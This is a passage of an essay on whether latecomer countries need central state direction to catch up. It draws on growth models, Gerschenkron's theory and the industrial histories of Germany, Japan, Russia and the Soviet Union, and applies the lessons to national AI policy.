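Protection also does better when the frontier grows faster. If the frontier grew by 20% per period and h and k stayed the same, the protected country would settle at 0.43 and the competitive one at 0.40. Neither would reach the halfway point, where competition becomes the better policy. Transformative AI might speed up the frontier, which gives defenders of state direction a better argument than the standard example does. But it might also make foreign techniques easier to adopt, which would raise h. The model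 does not show which effect would be larger.

### How well the evidence fits

Zilibotti compared 47 countries outside the group of long-standing rich economies between 1965 and 2014. Growth slowed as their output per worker approached the American level, and it slowed about twice as sharply where starting a firm took many official procedures as where it took few. This fits the model's prediction, but the counts of procedures date from 2004 or later, long after most of the growth they are supposed to explain, and Zilibotti treats the results as correlations only.

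The theory also holds that barriers help while a country is still poor, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against keeping them too long. The 2006 estimates suggested that high-barrier countries might converge faster when far from the frontier, but the difference was imprecise. Zilibotti's later comparison shows how quickly growth slowed as countries advanced, but it cannot show which group grew faster to begin with.

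Real slowdowns also tend to come much earlier than in the worked example. Zilibotti observes that many developing economies slow down at 25% to 30% of the frontier. He followed nine economies from the point where income per head first passed 15% of the American level. South Korea and Taiwan kept converging quickly for forty years or more, but Brazil, Peru, Thailand and several others did not.

Aghion and Bircan (2017), in *The Middle Income Trap from a Schumpeterian Perspective*, apply the theory to Argentina. Its income per head stayed at about 40% of the American level from 1890 through the 1930s, then fell further behind. They blame institutions and trade policies that suited capital accumulation and that Argentina never adapted to innovation. This may be right, but many other explanations could also account for a single country's decline.

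Their evidence on individual firms is more useful for policy. In British data, stronger competition led firms near the frontier of their industry to innovate more, since a firm level with its rivals has a lot to gain by getting ahead. Firms far behind tended to be discouraged from innovating, because competition reduced what they could earn by catching up. Most countries have firms of both kinds, so a single national policy of either protection or competition will be wrong for some of them. An authority could in principle set a different policy for each industry, but it would have to track how far behind each one was.

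### Why support is hard to withdraw

Switching from protection to competition is hard in practice because the firms that would lose from it are rich and well connected, largely as a result of the policy's success. In an earlier version of their paper, Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2002) modeled those firms bribing politicians to keep the barriers up, and found that this made countries more likely to get stuck. Aghion and Bircan call this the "rent-shield effect" and give as an example the chaebol, the family-controlled conglomerates that grew large during South Korea's industrial drive.

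The politics are harder because missing the right moment to end protection has no dramatic effect. In the worked example, a protected country at 0.60 moves up to 0.629 in the next period, while competition would have taken it to 0.638. A minister who wanted to end protection would have to confront the country's biggest employers for a gain of about one percentage point, while the country was still catching up.

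Governments can also return to an earlier growth model. China opened much of its economy to competition in the 1990s, and Zilibotti argues that by the later 2000s it had reached a stage where growth required more innovation. The stimulus program of November 2008 then gave state bodies a leading role in investment again, which he thinks probably prolonged investment-led growth beyond the point where it was useful. The program was a response to a crisis, and it could have this effect without anyone lobbying for a return to the old model.

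### Rulers who prefer to stay behind

In the models discussed so far, the state wants the country to catch up, even if its favored firms get in the way. Gerschenkron came to see that some states had not wanted industry at all. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) quotes his later judgment that Austria-Hungary's rulers saw railroads as "carriers of the dreaded revolution".

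Acemoglu and Robinson call the mechanism the political replacement effect. In their model, a new technology costs nothing to adopt and raises output, so a ruler certain to stay in power would always accept it. But new technology can make a ruler easier to remove. It may enrich merchants and factory owners, who then compete for power, or it may create unrest in new places, so the ruler no longer knows where to send the army. Citizens would gain enough to compensate the ruler, but they could not credibly promise to keep paying someone who had lost power.

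A ruler's choice to adopt a new technology can depend on how secure the ruler's hold on power is. Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year without the technology and 120 with it. The chances below of keeping power are invented.

| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power without it | Chance with it | Expected income without it | Expected income with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very secure | 99% | 97% | 99 | 116 | Adopt |
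| Fairly secure but afraid | 90% | 70% | 90 | 84 | Block |
| Facing strong rivals | 30% | 40% | 30 | 48 | Adopt |

A very secure ruler has little to fear from adoption. A ruler facing strong rivals will probably lose power unless the economy improves, so adoption raises the chance of keeping it. A ruler between these extremes has a good position and could lose it. Acemoglu and Robinson add that blocking is more likely when power brings large rents, such as income from land worked by serfs, and less likely when a country fears invasion. They suggest that defeat in the Crimean War changed Russian rulers' minds and that American naval pressure changed Japanese rulers' minds.

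They use the model to explain why some of Europe industrialized much faster than the rest. On an index where Britain in 1900 is 100, industrial output per person rose from 15 to 85 in Germany between 1860 and 1913, but only from 8 to 20 in Russia. They attribute this partly to the German aristocracy's greater security. But security is hard to measure without looking at what happened later. In 1850, the tsar might well have seemed the safest ruler in Europe. Yet the tsars were right to worry, because industrialization brought unrest to the cities and then the revolution of 1905.

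In Gerschenkron's account of Russia, the state led industrialization because nobody else had the power to start it. But a state with that much power can also prevent others from starting, which is a problem for anyone who treats his account as a recommendation. If a single office licensed every large data center in a country, it could speed up the use of AI under a confident government and slow it down under one that feared what independent companies or its opponents might do with AI. Dispersed control makes a coordinated push harder, but it also keeps one frightened ruler from stopping all use of AI in the country.

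### When the models apply to AI

In these models, state direction is justified only if the technique already exists, the investment is too large for private firms to finance, and the state can later withdraw its support.

Latecomers in AI usually meet the first condition, but less fully as they get closer to the frontier. South Korea's best AI model is only months behind the frontier, so by the logic of the economic model, the country should care more about letting its best developers win than about protecting established ones.

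That does not necessarily apply to the rest of its economy. The a in the equation is the technology of a whole country, and a country can have one excellent model and thousands of firms that hardly use it. In that case, the government might have reason to let developers compete while helping hospitals and small manufacturers adopt AI. Gerschenkron's scheme does not cover a country at two stages of backwardness at once, because it has one main institution for each stage.

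Only some parts of AI require large, indivisible investments. A data center for training frontier models does, as a steelworks does, and few latecomers have investors who could finance one alone. A clinic may be able to run a small downloaded model on a computer it already owns. State funding is therefore easiest to justify for compute and hardest to justify for software that firms can copy. The shortage is a reason for the state to pay for compute, as it does in India, but not to own the companies that use it.

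A latecomer may lack the ability to absorb technology more than it lacks money. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) presents a newer model in which firms far from the frontier still find it easier to improve, but countries differ in how well they absorb what they borrow, depending on factors such as education and management. In the long run, every country in the model grows at the frontier's rate, but some remain further behind than others. Doubling a country's capacity to absorb technology would raise its long-run level by 88%, using the paper's illustrative parameter value. Secure property and cheaper credit would also raise that level.

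Their basic model gives no special role to a central authority. A variation comes closer to Gerschenkron's view. If countries below some threshold are much worse at absorbing technology, they may stay far behind or keep falling further back, while those above it catch up in the usual way. One large effort by the state could then have lasting effects by carrying the country over the threshold. But that effort would have to improve schools, management and institutions. A government that bought chips and neglected these would probably stay below the threshold.

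Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson also warn that AI developed elsewhere may not suit latecomer countries. Companies design AI to save on whatever is scarce in rich economies. A system that replaces expensive office workers is worth less where such workers earn little, and adopting it faster would not help much. This weakens the first condition, because a technique that works in California may still be unproven in Nairobi.

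The third condition is probably the hardest to meet. A government can make its support easier to withdraw by fixing the term or tying the support to results that are hard to fake, such as sales abroad. A state monopoly is harder to end than any subsidy, because no competitor is ready to take over and the officials who would have to end it may be the ones who run it. A latecomer that expects to need a different policy in ten years therefore has a reason to prefer loans and shared compute to state ownership from the start.

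### Accidents and other omissions

All of these models assume that frontier technology is always available to latecomers. A latecomer may lack the skill or money to use it, but nobody can cut off access. Access to AI is less certain, as Anthropic's withdrawal of two systems in June 2026 showed, and the models provide no way to estimate how much a domestic backup would be worth.

The most serious omission from these models is catastrophic accidents. In the model of Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, random shocks help some firms and hurt others but average out to zero, so the worst outcome for the country is that it stops catching up. That simplification is reasonable for textiles, but much less so for nuclear reactors or for AI systems that could help someone make a weapon.

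Even a small risk of that kind can change which policy is better. Suppose an accident would halve a country's technology, and only one of the two policies in the worked example carries any risk of it. For a country at 0.20, protection gives the higher expected level of technology in the next period unless it carries more than a 19% chance of an accident. At 0.40, where the two policies differ less, a 4% chance is enough to make competition better. At 0.60, competition is better for growth, but a 3% chance of an accident under competition would make the two about equal, and a higher chance would make protection better.

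Growth models can't show whether concentrated control makes accidents more or less likely, a question Hadshar and Davidson could not settle for a single American project. Averages also understate the problem, because a country can rebuild after losing half its technology but not after a disaster that kills most of its people.

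## Late industrializers before 1945

Gerschenkron based his theory on a few European countries that industrialized in the century after Britain. They all borrowed from Britain but made very different decisions about who should own factories, lend money and train engineers. Their records, along with those of the United States and Japan, are the oldest evidence on whether a latecomer needs central control.

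### How far the followers got

Acemoglu and Robinson take their index of industrial output per person from the economic historian Paul Bairoch. Britain in 1900 is 100 on this index. The last two columns below compare each country with Britain in the same year.

| Country | 1860 | 1913 | Share of British level, 1860 | Share of British level, 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 64 | 115 | 100% | 100% |
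| United States | 21 | 126 | 33% | 110% |
| Germany | 15 | 85 | 23% | 74% |
| France | 20 | 59 | 31% | 51% |
| Austria-Hungary | 11 | 32 | 17% | 28% |
| Italy | 10 | 26 | 16% | 23% |
| Spain | 11 | 22 | 17% | 19% |
| Russia | 8 | 20 | 13% | 17% |
| Japan | 7 | 20 | 11% | 17% |
| China | 4 | 3 | 6% | 3% |

The United States overtook Britain, and Germany closed most of the gap, though neither national government owned much manufacturing. Catching up therefore did not require state ownership of industry. Russia, whose government did more than most to steer industry, gained only about five percentage points on Britain.

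The table cannot show whether central control helped or harmed any of these countries. Russia differed from Germany in schooling, law, farming and geography as well as in policy, and it might have done even worse without its state railways. Figures per person also don't show the total size of a country's industry. With the 1910 populations that Munro (2013) gives in *Russia*, Russia's total industrial output comes to more than half of Germany's, which mattered a good deal in a war. Industrial output is also not the same as prosperity. France was 31% behind Germany in industrial output per person in 1913, but only 13% behind in GDP per person, according to a second set of estimates that Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce.

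### Germany and the United States

Germany had a strong state, but no single authority ran its industry. The imperial government put tariffs on iron and grain from 1879, and Prussia, the largest German state, bought up most of its private railways. Private owners kept nearly all the factories. The individual states, rather than the imperial government, ran the technical colleges that trained engineers and chemists for industry.

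Cartels and universal banks did some of the coordinating. In a cartel, rival producers agree on prices or output. German courts enforced these agreements as ordinary contracts. A universal bank lends to companies, sells and holds their shares, and often has a seat on their boards. In Gerschenkron's theory, these banks played the leading role in Germany's industrialization.

Good's figures only partly support that view. German bank assets grew from 5% of gross national product in 1850 to 16% in 1870, the fastest growth among the eight countries in the sample. But English bank assets had already reached about 30% by 1803, and Deutsche Bank, later the most famous of the universal banks, opened only in 1870. Good suggests that German banks may have been catching up with the demands of an industrial revolution already underway.

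The United States centralized even less. Congress set high tariffs after the Civil War and gave public land to railroads and colleges, but the country had no central bank between 1836 and 1913. Individual states chartered most corporations and competed to attract them by loosening their laws. Private financiers and company founders decided which industries to build. The country also had vast farmland and mineral deposits, millions of immigrants and a huge domestic market, advantages that few latecomers today can match.

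Both national governments favored industry mainly through tariffs, and economists still disagree about how much these helped. Andreoni and Kattel (2023), in *States of Innovation*, call industrial policy a major driver of every successful industrialization. Yet Russia and Spain also had high tariffs and stayed far behind. Juhász and Steinwender, in *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence*, found many kinds of nineteenth-century policies but few studies measuring their effects.

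### Switzerland, Sweden and Denmark

Several small countries did well with even less state direction. Bairoch's estimates of industrialization per person (Britain in 1900 = 100) put Switzerland at 87 in 1913, slightly above Germany, and Sweden at 67, above France. Swiss manufacturers built up cotton, watches, machinery and chemicals in a loose federation that had no national patent law until 1888. Sweden exported timber and iron before its engineering firms became known for telephones and ball bearings. Danish farmers owned cooperative dairies and sold butter to Britain.

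The Swiss federation founded a polytechnic in Zurich, Sweden built the main railway lines and left many others to private companies, and all three countries had widespread primary schooling. But none of these governments chose a set of industries and directed the nation's savings into them.

Small countries could specialize more narrowly than large ones. Denmark could live by selling food to Britain, but Russia had too many people to support itself by exporting butter or watches. Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries also had rich neighbors with markets, machines and engineers they could draw on. A small latecomer with good access to foreign technology can probably learn more from these small countries than a large, isolated one.

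Sweden and Denmark also fit Gerschenkron's theory poorly. Good measured backwardness by how late a country's rapid industrialization began, which put both in the most backward group, with Russia and Italy. According to the theory, only the state could have started industrialization in these countries. Yet bank assets already equaled 49% of Sweden's national product in 1880 and 30% of Denmark's in 1870, compared with 18% of Russia's in 1884.

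A defender of Gerschenkron can answer that the Scandinavians industrialized late without being very backward, since they had literate populations and working banks. That seems right, but it implies that a country would need central direction because it lacked schools and banks, and that lateness alone would not be enough.

### Tsarist Russia

The shortages were real in Russia. Sergei Witte, finance minister from 1892 to 1903, kept tariffs high, pushed ahead with the Trans-Siberian Railway and ordered rails and locomotives from domestic plants at generous prices. He put the ruble on the gold standard in 1897 to reassure foreign lenders. Most factories remained privately owned, many by foreigners, so Witte's power came from allocating money and orders.

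According to Munro, Russia gained from starting late because its manufacturers could buy machines that other countries had already improved and made cheaper. After the 1880s, Russian plants were generally larger and more modern than Western ones. French, British, Belgian and German investors supplied much of the capital. The result was a few pockets of advanced, mostly foreign-owned heavy industry in a country of poor peasants.

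The Russian government that built the railways had also helped to keep those peasants poor, so it was making up for a shortage that it had partly caused. It did not abolish serfdom until 1861, and Gerschenkron thought it handled the reform so badly that the reform held industry back for decades. In his view, skilled and mobile workers were even scarcer than capital.

Paul Gregory, an American economist, later reconstructed Russia's national income and took a more favorable view of the economy than Gerschenkron had. By his estimates, total output grew by a little over 3% a year between 1885 and 1913, and both farm output and consumption rose. If he is right, the state did not have to impoverish the countryside to pay for industry. Harrison (1991), in *Ob ekonomicheskom roste do revoliutsii i posle nee*, credits Gregory with doing more than anyone else in the West to make such measurements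 possible, but warns against idealizing the pre-revolutionary economy.

The farm figures in Munro's lecture notes give some support to both of them. Russia's annual output per male farm worker rose 57%, from 7 million calories in 1880 to 11 million in 1910. But German output rose from 14.5 million to 25 million, so Russian farmers fell further behind even though they improved a great deal.

Gregory's work weakens the case that Russia needed a coercive state, but it does not show that Witte's policies were useless. Agricultural growth may have depended partly on the railways, which carried grain to the ports. Industry also grew quickly in the last years before the First World War, long after Witte had left office, when banks had become more important. Gerschenkron's theory predicts this shift from the state to banks, but large military orders in the same years make it hard to say how far the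 state had withdrawn.

### Japan builds factories and sells them

Japan tried state ownership on a large scale and gave up most of it within about fifteen years. American warships had forced the country to open its ports in 1854. In 1868 a group of samurai overthrew the shogun, Japan's military ruler, and governed in the name of the emperor Meiji. They wanted modern weapons, and no private business seemed able to make them. Mitsui and Sumitomo, two old merchant houses, had adopted foreign technology only to improve their traditional silk and copper businesses.

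Japan's new government therefore built the industries itself. *Japan's ultimately unaccursed natural resources-financed industrialization* (Morck and Nakamura, 2018) describes state shipyards, railways, cotton mills, glassworks, sugar refineries and a brewery. It compares the program to the "Big Push" that the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan proposed in 1943. He argued that a poor country must build many industries at once because each needs the others as suppliers and customers, and that only a state could coordinate them.

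The Meiji government expected its factories to lose money at first and planned to cover the losses with profits from state mines. But the factories had no budgets of their own. Each ministry paid the losses of all its enterprises together, so a manager who overspent passed most of the cost on to others. Losses soon far exceeded the income from mining.

Between 1872 and 1883 the Japanese government borrowed ¥292 million at home, about seven times a typical annual budget. It also printed money to put down a rebellion in 1877, and by 1881 prices were 62% above their 1873 level. The state enterprises, which Morck and Nakamura blame for the crisis, were not its only cause. Payments to former lords and samurai had taken between a third and a half of the budget until 1876, when the government replaced the payments with bonds.

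From 1878 each enterprise had to produce its own budget and balance sheet, which showed officials where the worst losses were. In 1880 the government offered to sell fourteen loss-making enterprises for what it had spent on them, but found almost no buyers. It began accepting the highest bid in 1884, and by 1896 it had sold 26 major enterprises. Morck and Nakamura compare each enterprise's sale price with its book value, which is roughly what the state had invested, so a ratio of 1 means the state recovered its money.

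| Enterprise | Year of sale | Price | Price divided by book value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miike coal mine | 1888 | ¥4,590,439 | 6.86 |
| Sado gold mine | 1896 | ¥1,600,000 | 1.82 |
| Shinmachi silk mill | 1887 | ¥141,000 | 1.10 |
| Tomioka silk mill | 1893 | ¥121,460 | 0.54 |
| Nagasaki shipyard | 1887 | ¥459,000 | 0.44 |
| Shinagawa glassworks | 1885 | ¥79,950 | 0.27 |
| Kamaishi iron mine | 1887 | ¥12,600 | 0.006 |

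Morck and Nakamura conclude that the state did much better with mines than with other enterprises, because the average ratio was 1.21 for mines and 0.50 for the others. That conclusion depends heavily on Miike, without which the average for mines falls to about 0.61. The median mine, like the median factory, sold for about half of what the state had put in. The ratios are also rough, because most of the book values date from 1885 and ignore inflation.

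A factory that the government sold at a low price may still have been worth building. The government had paid foreign engineers to install machinery and train Japanese workers, and private firms benefited even when they bought nothing. Sumitomo, for example, bid for none of the state enterprises but hired engineers away from the state mines. Morck and Nakamura accept that the losses in effect subsidized later private industry, but doubt that the subsidy was efficient. Nobody knows how soon Mitsui or Mitsubishi would have built modern factories if the state had not done so first.

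After the sales, the government kept the telegraph, its railways and its most important arms plants. It founded only one more industrial enterprise before the Second World War, the Yawata steelworks, which opened in 1901 after Mitsui and Mitsubishi declined to build it because they lacked the funds. Gerschenkron expected a state to be necessary for this kind of large, indivisible investment. Subsidies to business averaged just 1.7% of the budget from 1890 to 1904.

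Morck and Nakamura call this period laissez-faire, which is a little too strong. Treaties with the Western powers restricted Japan's economic policy, and Andreoni and Kattel note that it regained its freedom only in 1911, so some of its free trade was involuntary. The government had also given Mitsubishi ships and, from 1875, paid it ¥250,000 a year to carry mail.

Private control was itself highly concentrated. The zaibatsu, business groups each owned by one family, bought many of the state enterprises and used mining profits to enter new industries. Mitsui subsidized two steelworks for many years until they made money, much as the Meiji planners had hoped to do with their own factories. But the family risked its own fortune and had to compete with other families trying the same thing. According to Morck and Nakamura, Japan did have a Big Push, but several private groups carried it out.

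By 1920 Japan already had an industrial economy that Morck and Nakamura compare to France's. Army officers took control of the government and built a centralized war economy only in the 1930s. But later observers often took Japan's military power as confirmation that a poor country needed state control to industrialize quickly.

### Japan's dictionaries and technical books

The Meiji state's most useful contribution to industry may have been technical literature in Japanese, which would have cost much less than a factory. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein 2025) argues that Japanese entrepreneurs could not make good use of Western techniques until they could read about them in Japanese. The researchers searched library catalogs in 33 languages and found that 84% of all technical books in 1870 were in English,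 French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic.

Translation into Japanese was difficult because the language had no words for most of the new machines. The adviser who planned Japan's first cotton-spinning mill had to wait a year for someone to translate an English book into Dutch, which the adviser could read. Government translators began to solve the problem by coining terms from Chinese characters that educated Japanese already knew. They called the telegraph *denshin*, or "electric message." After the government published English-Japanese dictionaries in 1862 and 1871, the number of new Japanese words rose from about 100 a year to more than 1,000.

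Providing translations centrally had two advantages. It could give readers consistent terms, such as a single word for a steam valve, which no individual translator could make the others adopt. It could also fund translations that private publishers had little reason to pay for because competitors could paraphrase them. The researchers searched for biographies of everyone known to have translated a technical book between 1870 and 1885, and found that 74% had worked for the government. The number of technical books in Japan's national library rose from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890.

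Exports changed at about the same time. Manufactures made up about a quarter of Japan's exports from 1868 to 1883, with no upward trend, and then rose to around 60% by 1896. To test whether the books had anything to do with this, Juhász and colleagues estimated how much each industry could learn from Britain's industrial revolution. They compared the words in 460 English-language technical manuals with those in summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852, using a standard measure called cosine similarity:

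score for industry i = (P · Mᵢ) / (|P| × |Mᵢ|)

P lists how often each word or two-word phrase appears in the patents, and Mᵢ does the same for the industry's manuals, with less weight on words that are common everywhere. The score is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn had the highest score, 0.146, and lead had one of the lowest, 0.007. The score does not depend on which books the Japanese chose to translate, which matters because officials may have favored industries that were going to grow anyway.

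The researchers then compared the scores with export growth between the early 1880s and the years just before 1910. Among 71 Japanese industries, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with export growth 12 percentage points a year faster, with a margin of error from roughly 6 to 19 points. In a slightly smaller sample, it was also associated with productivity growth 1.2 points faster. The score explains only about 11% of the variation in export growth among Japanese industries.

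In the rest of the world, industries with high scores tended to grow more slowly than others. In regions that spoke one of the four main technical languages, high-scoring industries did not have this disadvantage, but they had hardly any advantage either. This fits the idea that a lack of readable books was a handicap, but the evidence for the value of books would be stronger if high-scoring industries in those regions had clearly grown faster than others.

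The timing is more persuasive. From 1875 to 1880, Japan's high-scoring industries grew more slowly than its others, as in much of Asia. The relationship between score and growth turned positive around 1890, after the burst of publishing, and by 1895 it was unlikely to be due to chance. A fixed Japanese trait, such as a respect for learning, would not explain the reversal.

But other changes in the 1880s might explain it. The government was selling its factories and had just ended inflation. By Morck and Nakamura's exchange rates, the yen also lost 38% of its value against the pound between 1885 and 1896, which made Japanese goods cheaper abroad. These changes should have helped many industries, whatever their scores, but factories with a lot of machinery may have gained more from stable finance. Juhász and colleagues found much the same pattern when they looked only at manufacturing, left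 out textiles or metals, and allowed for each industry's use of steam power. Those checks make the rival explanations less likely but don't rule them out.

The books were only one part of a larger program. The government hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, whose pay made up about 2% of its spending in 1876. By 1890, 91% of boys and 72% of girls were in elementary school. A land tax introduced in 1873 paid for much of this, and by 1884 Japan was collecting eight times as much tax per person as China. Without such a tax system and a literate population, a translation office would probably have achieved much less.

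Juhász and colleagues believe that easy access to technical knowledge was necessary for industrialization but not sufficient. Even if they are right, the state did not always have to provide it. Swedish and Danish had even fewer technical books than Russian in 1870, but an educated Swede could learn to read German much more easily than an educated Japanese person could. State provision was most valuable where the local language was very different from those of the leading countries and private translators could not meet the need.

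None of this required a monopoly. The government paid for the dictionaries and many of the translations, and anyone could use them, including competing mills, schools and publishers. The nearest equivalent in AI may be a public collection of text and speech in a language that foreign developers neglect. A ministry could build one without owning any AI companies, and let them all train on it.

### Testing Gerschenkron's predictions

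Economic historians have also tested Gerschenkron's theory directly. Barsby (1969), in *Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development*, lists six predictions. The more backward a country was, the faster its manufacturing should grow once rapid industrialization began, and the less its agriculture should contribute to growth. A more backward country should also have larger plants, more emphasis on producers' goods such as steel and machinery, slower growth in consumption, and a greater role for banks or the state.

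Barsby had suitable data to test only three of the six hypotheses about backwardness: those on manufacturing growth, producers' goods and agriculture. He ranked France, Germany, Denmark, Sweden, Russia and Italy by backwardness and checked whether the order matched their later development. With only six countries, a rank correlation of 0.6 or more would arise by chance about one time in eight, so only a nearly perfect match would be strong evidence.

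At least one comparison supports Gerschenkron's prediction that later industrializers grow faster once rapid growth begins. Danish manufacturing grew faster after 1870 than French or German manufacturing had in their earlier periods of rapid growth. Russia and Italy grew slowly overall between 1860 and 1913, but this does not refute the prediction, because rapid growth had not yet begun in either country for much of that time.

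The evidence on producers' goods is harder to reconcile with Gerschenkron's argument. The later a country started, the larger the share of these goods in its manufacturing. The rank correlation was 0.94, so the two rankings differed only in the order of one neighboring pair. But Barsby measured that share at the beginning of rapid growth, before the effort that was supposed to have produced it. Late countries had apparently been adopting modern machinery gradually for years. If that is right, a latecomer may need less of a sudden, coordinated push than Gerschenkron thought.

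The prediction about institutions did no better when Good tested it on banks. Bank assets grew fastest in the moderately backward countries, Germany and Belgium, as the theory requires. But at the end of their rapid growth these countries had smaller banking sectors, relative to their economies, than either England or the most backward group.

Later scholars examined the theory country by country. In *Patterns of European Industrialization*, edited by Sylla and Toniolo (1991), Giovanni Federico and Toniolo found that German banks may have contributed little to Italy's growth, which had several causes. Good could not confirm the theory for Austria-Hungary. Olga Crisp found Russian evidence that conflicted with it, including steady growth in agriculture, and Gregory argued that Russia had lacked a strong middle class, among other important things. Giedeman and Compton (2018) point out that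 the book has only five lines on Switzerland, which might have been an especially useful test.

Gerschenkron's defenders have some good replies. Lynne Kiesling, reviewing the book in 1996, wrote that Crisp did not explain how Russia could have been advanced if its government had to supply the capital for railways. She made the same objection to the book's chapter on France. A private capital market that cannot finance railways is close to what Gerschenkron meant by backwardness. Barsby also conceded that Gerschenkron might have measured backwardness differently and reached quite different results.

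In another defense of the theory, Good suggests that banks may have mattered for their guidance rather than their size. A banker on the board of a steel company could improve its decisions even if the bank was small. This is plausible, but it makes the theory much harder to test, since nobody has a measure of good advice for eight countries. The same defense would work for almost any institution that happened to exist in a successful country.

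In his chapter on Germany, Richard Tilly points out the more basic problem that Gerschenkron did not explain why states behave as they do. Russia's rulers resisted railways before the Crimean War but built them on a huge scale afterwards, when the country was, if anything, slightly less backward.

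## Was central planning necessary? The Soviet test

The Bolsheviks seized power in 1917, and from 1928 Stalin's government ran the economy through Five Year Plans. It owned the factories, allocated investment, set output targets and forced most peasants onto collective farms. This was about as much central control as any latecomer has tried. Many foreigners admired the early results, and some thought every industrial country would eventually have to plan its economy.

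### Why planning seemed inevitable

In *The Socialists' Hypotheses and the Road to Serfdom*, Benzecry, Jensen and Smith (2025) traced this belief through the British and American writers whom the economist Friedrich Hayek was answering. These writers argued that capitalism was bound to produce monopolies, mainly because modern technology favored very large firms. They expected monopolists to turn their wealth into political power, and believed that only state ownership or control of the key industries could protect democracy from them.

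The economists Oskar Lange, Evan Durbin and Henry Dickinson, the political theorist Harold Laski, the Labour politician Hugh Dalton and the American writer Stuart Chase all held some version of this view. Lange thought regulation was hopeless because large firms would put their efforts into influencing regulators, until "the best lobbyist becomes the most successful business leader." Laski expected that either capitalism or democracy would have to be given up. Even Britain's Liberal Party, which wanted a middle way, treated monopoly as inevitable.

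They agreed less about ownership. Barbara Wootton, an economist and a colleague of Hayek's, argued that the state could give directives to private owners instead of replacing them. By 1944 Lange and his co-author Abba Lerner wanted to keep much private enterprise, because citizens who did not depend on the state for a living could stand up to it. Dickinson warned that an irresponsible planner could create "the greatest tyranny that the world has ever seen," but thought the danger would pass if planners made freedom their aim.

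These writings are good evidence of what some prominent intellectuals believed, but they cannot show how common the belief was, because Benzecry and colleagues selected people Hayek had engaged with. They are also poor evidence that planning was necessary. Several of the writers already wanted the state to own the whole economy, and saw nationalizing a few industries as a first step that would provoke less resistance. Wootton and Dalton also pointed to the Soviet Union as a working example, so the case for planning in Britain rested partly on what people thought was happening in Russia.

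### Hayek's reply

In *Planning, Science, and Freedom* (1941), since republished by Mises Daily, Hayek attacked the first step of the argument. He quoted the final report of the Temporary National Economic Committee, a large American inquiry into the concentration of economic power. The committee concluded that the claim that big plants must drive out small ones "finds scant support in any evidence that is now at hand." Hayek blamed governments for most monopolies, and Germany's tariffs and legally binding cartels give this view some support.

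But the committee was studying the United States, which had the largest market in the world. A small country may have room for only one steelworks. Even there, imports can limit the steelworks' prices, or a regulator can if imports don't. Technology may therefore make a monopoly hard to avoid in particular industries, but this doesn't establish that the state must own them, let alone plan the rest of the economy. Likewise, the high cost of training AI doesn't establish that the state must own the laboratories.

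Hayek also objected to central planning on political grounds. He argued that the planners of a whole economy have to decide whether steel should go into tractors, apartments or tanks, and settle thousands of similar questions. No majority will agree on all the answers, so the planners must impose their own and then treat criticism as sabotage. He concluded that comprehensive planning inevitably leads to dictatorship. Britain nationalized coal, railways and steel after 1945 and remained a democracy. This doesn't refute Hayek, because Britain never tried to plan its whole economy in his sense, but it does show that his argument has little bearing on a government that owns a few industries or a public data center.

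### What a planner would have to know

Hayek's best-known argument is that a central planner cannot use everything that all the managers know, even though the planner probably knows more than any one of them. Much of what managers know concerns temporary local circumstances. For example, a mill manager may know that one machine is about to fail, that two of the workers could repair it by Friday, and that a supplier has cotton to spare this week. These facts would change before a report reached the capital.

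Some of this knowledge is also hard to put into words. The machine's operator may hear that something is wrong without being able to explain how they can tell. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi later called this tacit knowledge.

Prices let people act on such facts without anyone reporting them. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less copper or switch to another metal, though hardly any of them have heard of the flood. Hayek compared prices to gauges that show each firm the effect of distant events in a few figures. He also argued that a planner could not decide the outline and leave the details to others, because a sensible outline depends on the details.

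The planners' best answer was that a computer could do the same job. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed a way to find the best use of limited resources, now known as linear programming. In its general form, the planner must

choose x to maximize c · x, subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0

Here x lists how much of each good to produce, and c is the value the planner puts on one unit of each. A records how much of every input each good requires, and b is the supply of those inputs. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange wrote that an electronic computer could solve an economy's equations in less than a second, and described the market as an old-fashioned calculating device.

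Lange's answer deals with the arithmetic but takes the numbers in A, b and c as given, and Hayek's argument was about how planners would get those numbers. A factory manager who overstates how much steel the factory needs will find the next target easier to meet. Nobody knows the figures for a new production method until someone has tried it. The solution to Kantorovich's problem also assigns each scarce input a value equal to what one more unit of it would add. These values work much like prices, so even this method of planning partly recreates the price system it was meant to replace.

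Better technology weakens Hayek's argument. Sensors can report the state of a machine every second, and AI systems can learn from examples that nobody could turn into rules. But the same tools help individual firms make faster and more complicated decisions, which gives a planner more to keep up with. They also do not remove a manager's reasons to mislead the planner.

Soviet practice supports parts of both views. Historians who worked in the archives after 1991 found that the leadership set general goals, such as a tonnage of steel, while ministries and enterprises negotiated most prices and deliveries. The leadership evidently could not plan the details, as Hayek predicted. But it did set an outline for others to fill in, which he thought nobody could do without harm. Judging whether the harm outweighed the benefits requires looking at the results.

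### What the plans produced

The results looked impressive. *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) reports that between 1928 and 1940 Soviet output of pig iron rose 4.5-fold, electricity ninefold and machine tools twentyfold. GDP per head rose 80%. The share of the labor force in agriculture fell from 74% to 54%, and later data from the same economists show a larger fall.

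In *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, a summary of his 2003 book *Farm to Factory*, the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that consumption per head rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s. Historians had long believed that ordinary people gained nothing from Soviet economic growth before the war. Real wages fell in most urban jobs over the same period, and most of the gains went to peasants who moved to the cities, because even a badly paid factory worker consumed more than a villager had in 1928.

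None of these figures shows that planning caused the growth. Whether it did depends on what would have happened under other policies, which two groups of economists have tried to estimate.

### Allen's simulations

*A Multi-Sector Simulation Model of Soviet Economic Development* (Allen 1997) models the Soviet economy between 1928 and 1940. The version in Allen's book has about fifty equations and lets him change three policies separately.

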